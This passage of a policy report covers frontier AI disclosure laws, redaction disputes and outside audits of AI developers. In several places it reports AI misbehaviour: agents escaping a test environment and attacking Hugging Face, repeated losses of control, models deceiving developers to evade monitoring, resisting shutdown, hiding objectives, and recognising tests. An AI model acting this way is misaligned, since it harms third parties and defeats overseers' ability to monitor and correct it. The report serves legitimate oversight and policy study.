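| They are almost level | More dangerous | A small lead nearly decides who wins, and they have no agreement |
| They are far apart | Safer | The follower believes it and does not fear what the leader will do |
| How the leader's methods work | More dangerous | The follower has the chips and staff to use them |
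| How careful each rival is | Safer if they are careful, but may encourage carelessness if they are not | They can verify each other's precautions and respond quickly |
| Whether each is keeping an agreement | Safer | Monitoring reveals little else |
| How bad a disaster would be | Safer | Everyone believes the evidence and expects to suffer |

Frontier AI developers appear to be close together. If a small lead is decisive, then in the models the race is safer when rivals can check each other's precautions but can't see each other's exact capabilities. But nobody has measured how decisive a lead is. A company that falls a few months behind can still sell its products and catch up, which suggests that luck and later effort matter. A lead could become more decisive if the leading company's AI became good enough to speed up the company's research.

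Companies could report their capabilities to a regulator in confidence, roughly as Kolt and colleagues propose for training runs, without revealing to competitors how close the race is. Two rival states have no common regulator, so they would have to monitor each other or find an inspector that both trust.

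## What disclosure laws reveal once secrets are redacted

Three American states and the European Union now require developers of frontier AI to publish some information about their models' dangers and to report more confidentially to an authority. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). Unlike California's training-data law, AB 2013, both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact trade secrets, so the public may learn much less than the disclosure duties suggest.

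The EU's AI Act is a far broader law, but part of it sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. One way to meet these duties is to follow a voluntary code of practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers; the audit duty applies only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, including foreign ones |
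| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, but the framework must go into detail | The same, plus information from yearly audits | A description of training data |
| What goes only to an authority | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same | The same | Technical documents; safety frameworks and model reports from developers that sign the code |
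| What they may redact | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law | The same | Probably much the same, since lawmakers modelled the act on the other two | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive |
| Who can challenge a redaction | No special procedure; the attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the act | The same | The attorney general enforces the act, and auditors check compliance | No special procedure in the Act, according to one critic |
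| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A share of worldwide turnover |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because developers run the same models across the country. But the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois will not enforce its most distinctive duties until 2028.

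### What Californians can read

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover. They include how the developer decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models used inside the company.

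The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. If it writes that it protects unreleased weights with access controls and regular security tests, it has covered the topic, but a reader still can't tell whether a criminal gang could steal the weights. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists nearly the same topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which should make a vague answer easier to challenge.

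SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and breaking one is a violation even if nobody is harmed. This makes a published promise more believable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. It is much harder to break a promise to "consider appropriate measures" than a promise to stop training at a particular test score. A developer may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

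SB 53 also requires developers to publish a second document when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. For smaller developers, this contains only basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The law counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to someone outside the company, and giving outsiders access only for evaluation doesn't count. A model used only by its own developer can therefore go without a public report indefinitely.

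### What only the state sees

SB 53 relies on confidential reporting for internal models. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

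The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Trade secrets should therefore be fairly safe. But the office gets only a summary, and the act gives it no express power to demand the full assessment. If a developer reports that it tested whether a model could evade oversight and found little risk, officials may not be able to tell how thorough the tests were.

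Developers can also choose another "reasonable" schedule in place of the three-month one, provided they tell the office in writing. In New York, the regulator has to agree to the change. Even three months is a long time, given how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

#### Incident deadlines

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York has the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is 72 hours, starting once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency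 Standards* (2026), and reports there go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

How much these deadlines reveal depends on what counts as an incident. California and New York recognise four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
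- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The list is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the theft would not by itself be reportable. A developer would also not have to report a loss of control that damaged only computers, unless the damage was catastrophic or the model had deceived the developer in the way the last item describes. Developers may report more than the law requires, but they have an obvious incentive to withhold what they can.

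The public will learn even less about individual cases. From January 2027, California's office must publish a yearly report of anonymised totals that leaves out anything that would compromise a trade secret. New York's first such report is due a year later. California's officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

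Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. It doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper, and engineers who don't manage these risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Still, an employee who knows that a quarterly summary left out a bad result can tell the state, which might otherwise never find out.

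### Europe's dispute over Article 78

The EU lets authorities ask for much of what American developers could withhold, but Ian Gauci, a technology lawyer in Malta, thinks companies may be able to refuse. Article 78 of the AI Act tells authorities to protect confidential information without letting this "prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that the balance favours companies. An authority may request only what is strictly necessary to assess a risk, a standard the Act doesn't define, and a company can often delay matters by calling something confidential.

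If an official asks for the method behind a developer's cyberattack tests and the developer answers that it is a trade secret, then on Gauci's reading the official may first have to show that the authority needs it. The Act provides no procedure for settling the dispute and no secure facility where an expert could examine the method in the meantime.

He gives no example of a developer blocking an authority this way under the AI Act, so this is a prediction. Developers also risk larger fines for obstructing an EU authority than for obstructing an American state. Gauci puts the Act's highest fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ceiling for general-purpose models is lower, but it also rises with turnover. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that qualifies as a large developer.

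#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Gauci finds a better approach in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Someone had asked a credit-scoring company to explain an automated decision, as EU data protection law allows. The company had refused to give an intelligible explanation because its method was commercially confidential.

According to Gauci, the Court held that a company can't use trade secrecy as a blanket reason for refusing to explain. If the two sides disagree, a supervisory authority or court examines the disputed information and decides case by case, weighing the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, however complicated the algorithm is.

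This procedure lets the authority see a secret without publishing it. That avoids a common problem with secrecy claims, because outsiders can't judge whether a secret deserves protection without seeing it. But the ruling concerned one person's right to understand a decision about them, with the authority as referee. Under the AI Act, the authority itself requests the information, which is usually about a model rather than a decision. A court might well apply the same reasoning there, but the judgment doesn't require it to.

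Gauci would write the principle into the AI Act. A company would have 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality. If it failed, the information would automatically go to the regulator in a secure setting. He would also require companies to show a specific harm from disclosure, instead of making regulators prove that they need access. To provide the expertise, he suggests panels of specialists bound to confidentiality and secure rooms like those where financial regulators examine trading algorithms, funded by a levy on the industry.

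### Who checks a redaction in America

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer redact only what is "necessary" to protect an interest listed in the act. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. Neither act specifies who reviews this explanation. An attorney general could argue in court that an unnecessary redaction makes the document unlawful, but would first have to suspect a problem from the developer's own description.

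Hattingh predicted this difficulty in September 2025, when he examined bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. He worried about companies stretching the definition of a trade secret, but also about valid claims. In his example, a developer invents an efficient safety test that any rival could copy after hearing its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, and readers could not judge whether the test the model had passed was worthwhile.

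He proposed two changes. The first is a public-interest exception that would bar developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or the developer's protocols for managing them. Developers could still redact that information on other grounds, such as public safety, and the law could still explicitly exempt model weights.

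The second is a way to review redactions. A developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer could defend the secret or suggest another way to inform the public, such as publishing how often its test misses a dangerous ability but not how the test works. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials challenge a company's secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge. Several states have similar rules for fracking.

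#### What lawmakers changed

The final laws in California and New York contain neither proposal. New York's law is weaker in one respect than the bill Hattingh criticised, which would have let state officials ask for the unredacted document. The version the governor signed in December 2025 still required large developers to send their redacted safety protocol to the attorney general and a homeland security agency, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amended act, which replaced it in March 2026, drops that requirement. It also does not require third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

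New York could restore part of what it removed. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. If the office used that power to ask for unredacted copies, it could check redactions much as Hattingh suggested, but it still couldn't order a developer to publish a genuine trade secret, even if the public needed the information.

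Illinois adopted one of the checks Hattingh had considered promising. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the other two states have no equivalent requirement. Hattingh doubted that audits would settle disputes over what counts as a trade secret. Deciding that takes evidence and legal argument, and an auditor chosen by the developer may have little interest in starting the argument.

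Confidential summaries, incident reports and the Illinois audits have therefore partly addressed his concern that authorities would lack information, but his concern about the public remains unanswered. He also warned that a law which always protects trade secrets could strengthen a later claim that disclosure takes a company's property, because the company could say it had reasonably expected secrecy. Every year that developers redact without challenge probably strengthens that claim slightly.

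#### The case against carve-outs

Some supporters of transparency oppose exceptions like Hattingh's. Keller and Aplin (2026) argue in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency* that excluding areas of public interest from trade secret protection would probably create uncertainty, cover too much and still be ineffective. They prefer new forms of third-party participation and stewardship of the public interest, because what the public needs to know about AI keeps changing.

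Under Hattingh's standard, a developer deciding what to spend on a new safety test would not know whether a court would later find the test "necessary to reasonably inform the public". A developer that might have to publish its tests could spend less on inventing them, which would be a poor result for a safety law. Hattingh accepts that people could reasonably disagree about his standard, and suggests listing specific items that developers must always publish or may always withhold. A list would be clearer but would go out of date.

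The objection has less force against Hattingh's review procedure. An official can check whether redacted information is a trade secret under the existing definition, without any new exception. This would identify exaggerated claims without affecting valid ones. Hattingh considers the exception more important than the review procedure because it would also shape what companies expect from future laws, but he concedes that it might change little without review.

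Neither change would reveal information that a developer never wrote down. A company has to explain a redaction, but if it describes its tests only in general terms, it has nothing to redact. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to AB 2013 with very general summaries of their training data, and a safety framework can be just as general. Precise requirements for what the document must contain may therefore lead to more disclosure than strict limits on redaction.

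### The first year of SB 53

The most detailed guide to putting SB 53 into practice comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step. They think its main benefit is evidence about risks, which lawmakers can use to write better rules.

They also say that California still has important choices to make, including how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They argue that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, must make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

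Singer and colleagues know the law well but have ties to it. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the California report that inspired SB 53, and some contributors to the Carnegie assessment have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the confidential summaries.

Congress could override some or all of SB 53's duties by passing a law that pre-empts them. The California office that receives incident reports may also accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict.

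#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, a week after Carnegie's assessment appeared, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a July incident in which its AI agents left a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lawsuit is the clearest public example so far of a dispute over what a developer will show the state.

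The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the state's unfair competition law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct when it concerns catastrophic risk or a published framework.

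SB 53's reporting duty may not have covered the attack. A loss of control is reportable on that ground only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the complaint's account of the attack describes neither. The state might argue instead that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, but it would also have to show that the catastrophic risk was materially greater and that the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour. Either way, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported the attack to the Office of Emergency Services, because such reports are confidential.

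Bonta used subpoenas instead. His complaint says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and would not give details of every incident it knew about. But OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that this is the company's own count of lost control, not of confirmed cyberattacks.

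OpenAI disputes that it is hiding its failures. Its spokesman, quoted in the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. He also said every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. No court has ruled on the allegations, and a judge may find that OpenAI had good legal reasons for some of its redactions.

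The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, though the court might count violations differently. The other remedies could hurt OpenAI more, since they include giving up profits and a court order to change how it tests its models. Four advocacy groups also want court orders, and have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

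## What outside auditors may see and publish

Auditors can see material that a developer redacts from its public documents. But until Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028, American developers of frontier AI largely decide which auditors to admit, what to show them and what to let them publish.

### What each kind of access can establish

Suppose a developer claims that its new model never resists being switched off. An auditor who can only query the model, as a customer does, could stage 1,000 shutdowns and read the responses. If the model resisted in none of these tests, the auditor could be about 95% confident that it would resist in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. That would still allow for up to 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns, and the estimate assumes the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

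This assumption is weak because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated during evaluations that they were being tested. Apollo expects more capable models to hide their suspicions better. Auditors detect these suspicions mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Developers often don't show customers the full text, so an auditor needs special permission to read it.

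An auditor with a model's weights can also study the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. It also cites research in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors that didn't.

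Training records help auditors understand why a model behaves as it does. A model might pass a shutdown test only because its developer trained it on very similar tests. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, says an auditor needs training data and evaluation logs to find this out, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Auditors can also use these records to find when a worrying behaviour first appeared.

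Internal documents let an auditor compare what a company knew with what it told the public. Anthropic gave METR non-public material behind a report that rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Staff can tell an auditor things that nobody wrote down, such as which test the company abandoned after a bad result. They can also tell the auditor which records to ask for. But staff may misremember or have a grievance, so the auditor still needs records to confirm what they say.

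OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. But in September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo concluded that outside testers need to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

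### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell them:

- **AAL-1** describes the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. All frontier developers should start here.
- **AAL-2** is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole.
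- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still less for granted. Nobody can yet carry out such an audit.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It is also beyond current technology and organisation.

To check the claim about shutdowns, an AAL-1 auditor might test the model the company supplied and report that it never resisted. An AAL-2 auditor might also check whether employees use a different version internally and whether managers ignored an earlier failure. Neither could rule out that the company had carefully hidden something.

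Under the proposal, a company could protect secrets during an audit by showing its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to read, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

An audit can go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. Its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, organizations that would probably gain work if developers followed its advice.

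### How much access is enough

Auditors usually ask for more access and developers usually resist, but few researchers have measured what extra access achieves. Goyal and colleagues measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and its compute (the size of the auditing network).

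Their results differed across three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups of people | 1,650 small models that the researchers trained | More queries and a larger auditing network |
| Detect a developer that reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small models that the researchers trained | Access to internals, especially the layers nearest the input |
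| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer; further layers added little |

If a model approves 60% of one group's applications and 45% of another's, an auditor can estimate the gap of 15 percentage points by collecting enough of the model's answers, without knowing how the model produced them.

More queries and a larger network modestly improved lie detection. On a kind of lie that the auditor had not been trained on, a larger network still helped, but more access did not always help.

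Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers can sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, a developer that refused to reveal its model's internals might offer more queries instead. The second task suggests that such a trade would be unwise when the developer is cheating, because access mattered most in that case.

These experiments differ greatly from an audit of a frontier developer. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and the researchers did not test the value of documents, logs or interviews. They also note that a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

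### Three engagements in 2026

Real auditors have worked on very different terms, even when the same organisations were involved.

| | METR's pilot, February to March | Hugging Face inquiry, summer | OpenAI's agreements, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | METR designed the process and the companies agreed to take part | The investigators and OpenAI agreed seven questions in advance | Apollo and OpenAI agreed the claims, models and periods; METR sets its own priorities within one agreed training run |
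| Which staff the auditor could question | The companies answered a questionnaire | An OpenAI employee acted as technical contact | Apollo can question staff whom OpenAI has authorised, and may suggest others; Transluce can question researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Who could redact | Each company, for its own non-public information | OpenAI, for any non-public information | OpenAI, for confidential information, but under Apollo's terms not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
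| Whether the auditor could say so | Yes, but METR did so only when it thought a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk | Yes, and the investigators also described their edits | Apollo can, and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

#### METR's pilot

METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start a rogue deployment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought, and shared information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts to release, and then wrote a public report.

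METR already considered small rogue deployments plausible and expected them to become substantially harder to stop within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left.

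METR also acknowledges that it needed good relationships with the companies and set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The companies removed some interesting supporting details, and METR did not note these removals in the report because it did not consider them important enough.

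Letting auditors publish without company approval did not become standard practice. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed.

#### The Hugging Face inquiry

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three could not query the main model involved, so they could not directly test how it would act in slightly different circumstances.

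The auditors planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have had to judge the incident from an incomplete record.

There was still too much material for three people to read. Mother Jones quotes them as admitting that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. METR has argued that a full inquiry into such an incident should also trace the behaviour of the agents involved to its causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR says this could take weeks or months.

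METR and Redwood told Reuters that they changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They praised the access they eventually received, stood by their findings and said the published report omitted nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

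#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will study subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions, by examining four claims:

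1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will see relevant code, datasets and training records, including the rewards that models received, and can query unfinished versions of the models. Its access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because of technical difficulties.

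OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may question. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest candidates. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encouraged and the other on tests, internal use and detection. It can describe its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not answer. But it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

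Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If Apollo doesn't have those logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the gap. OpenAI can refuse, but Apollo can then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing, though not necessarily what.

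METR will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than what METR proposed for such assessments in October. METR also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the scope of that work was still under discussion in November.

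Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether to release a model.

Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it is less clearly an independent check.

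### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and the company said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

On 5 October, after making these pledges, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies reportedly feared that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

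Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October.

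OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. It went further in June, when it approved the whole of METR's post.

The reports of what the companies wanted in October come from unnamed sources, so outsiders can't fully check them. But Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, though in an audit the confidential information may include the evidence for an unwelcome finding.

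Anthropic's exception for new evaluators may apply to its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. When Anthropic announced in September that it had chosen Faculty, the two companies had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Evaluators would struggle to earn that trust if their clients could block a report.

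Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, asking for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how evaluators should work, so either a two-day visit or a four-month placement could plausibly satisfy it.

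OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors, but he says the agreements do not meet Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access.

### The dismissed safety employees

OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

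In the same article, OpenAI defends the programme, saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. The article includes no explanation from OpenAI for the dismissals. It also doesn't report the three as saying they were dismissed for supporting outside evaluation, so it is not evidence of retaliation. Other employees may still be more cautious about speaking to an auditor if they suspect a connection.

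### Which limits protect secrets

The laboratories have good reason to worry about leaks. METR received non-public information from four competing companies during its pilot, and Apollo's staff will see code and training rewards that a rival could use.

Some precautions for protecting a laboratory's secrets would weaken the audit. An employee is unlikely to criticise a manager while a colleague from the company is watching. An auditor who can work for only one laboratory at a time depends more on that laboratory for income. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period before people move between auditing and the AI industry, to keep auditors independent. The wait would also give secrets time to lose value.

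OpenAI is right that evaluators and developers have no agreed standard, although there are proposals. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works to produce a checklist of what every evaluation should disclose, including who the auditor was, what it could access and who reviewed the results. The Canadian government has published general principles in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The lack of a standard may explain why the four assessors have different terms, but not why OpenAI offered less access than Altman had described.

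Critics object to the narrow scope of the agreements. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, makes similar criticisms. A narrow scope can allow more thorough work. Six people can learn more about four claims in four months than three people could about a whole incident in six days. A narrow scope becomes a problem if the developer uses it to steer auditors away from a model or period it knows went badly.

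Restrictions on interviews are harder to justify. Apollo's staff will already see confidential code, and OpenAI can redact secrets from their reports, so approving each interviewee does little more to keep secrets from being published. It does let OpenAI know who has spoken to the auditors. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, but an employee with a complaint may not want OpenAI to receive that request.

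Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that an evaluator can disagree with a company whose cooperation it needs. But the admissions about METR's pilot and the Hugging Face inquiry show that concern for these relationships with companies also affected what evaluators published.

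Contracts could protect secrets without suppressing findings by separating conclusions from sensitive details. Suppose an auditor finds that a monitoring system missed 30 of 100 staged attacks. The company could reasonably redact how the attacks worked, since an attacker might copy them. It should not be able to remove the number missed or the auditor's judgement that the system is inadequate. The company could correct factual errors within a fixed period, as METR allowed in its pilot, but would have no right to approve the text.

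The auditor should be free to disclose every refusal of access and any early withdrawal by the company. Apollo's terms partly meet this standard, because they let Apollo report what it was unable to assess. METR's pilot did not, because a company could withdraw without the auditor disclosing it. Employees would need a private way to contact the auditor, and the company should not be able to end the work early because of an unfavourable finding.

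Some information is both a trade secret and an audit finding. If a profitable training method also teaches a model to hide its mistakes, the auditor can't fully explain the danger without describing the method. The auditor could publish the conclusion and give the full evidence to a regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests sharing unredacted reports with boards and, in some cases, regulators. The regulator could also settle disputes over redactions, much as authorities do under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

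## How to check a claim without seeing the secret behind it

An auditor who works inside a developer sees its secrets, so the developer has to trust the auditor to keep them. Another approach lets the checker learn whether a claim is true and almost nothing else. Inspectors already work this way in private chemical plants, and computer scientists are trying to use cryptography to do the same for AI models.

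### Managed access in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons but not the industrial chemicals they can be made from, many of which have ordinary commercial uses. Member states therefore declare the relevant plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them to check the declarations.

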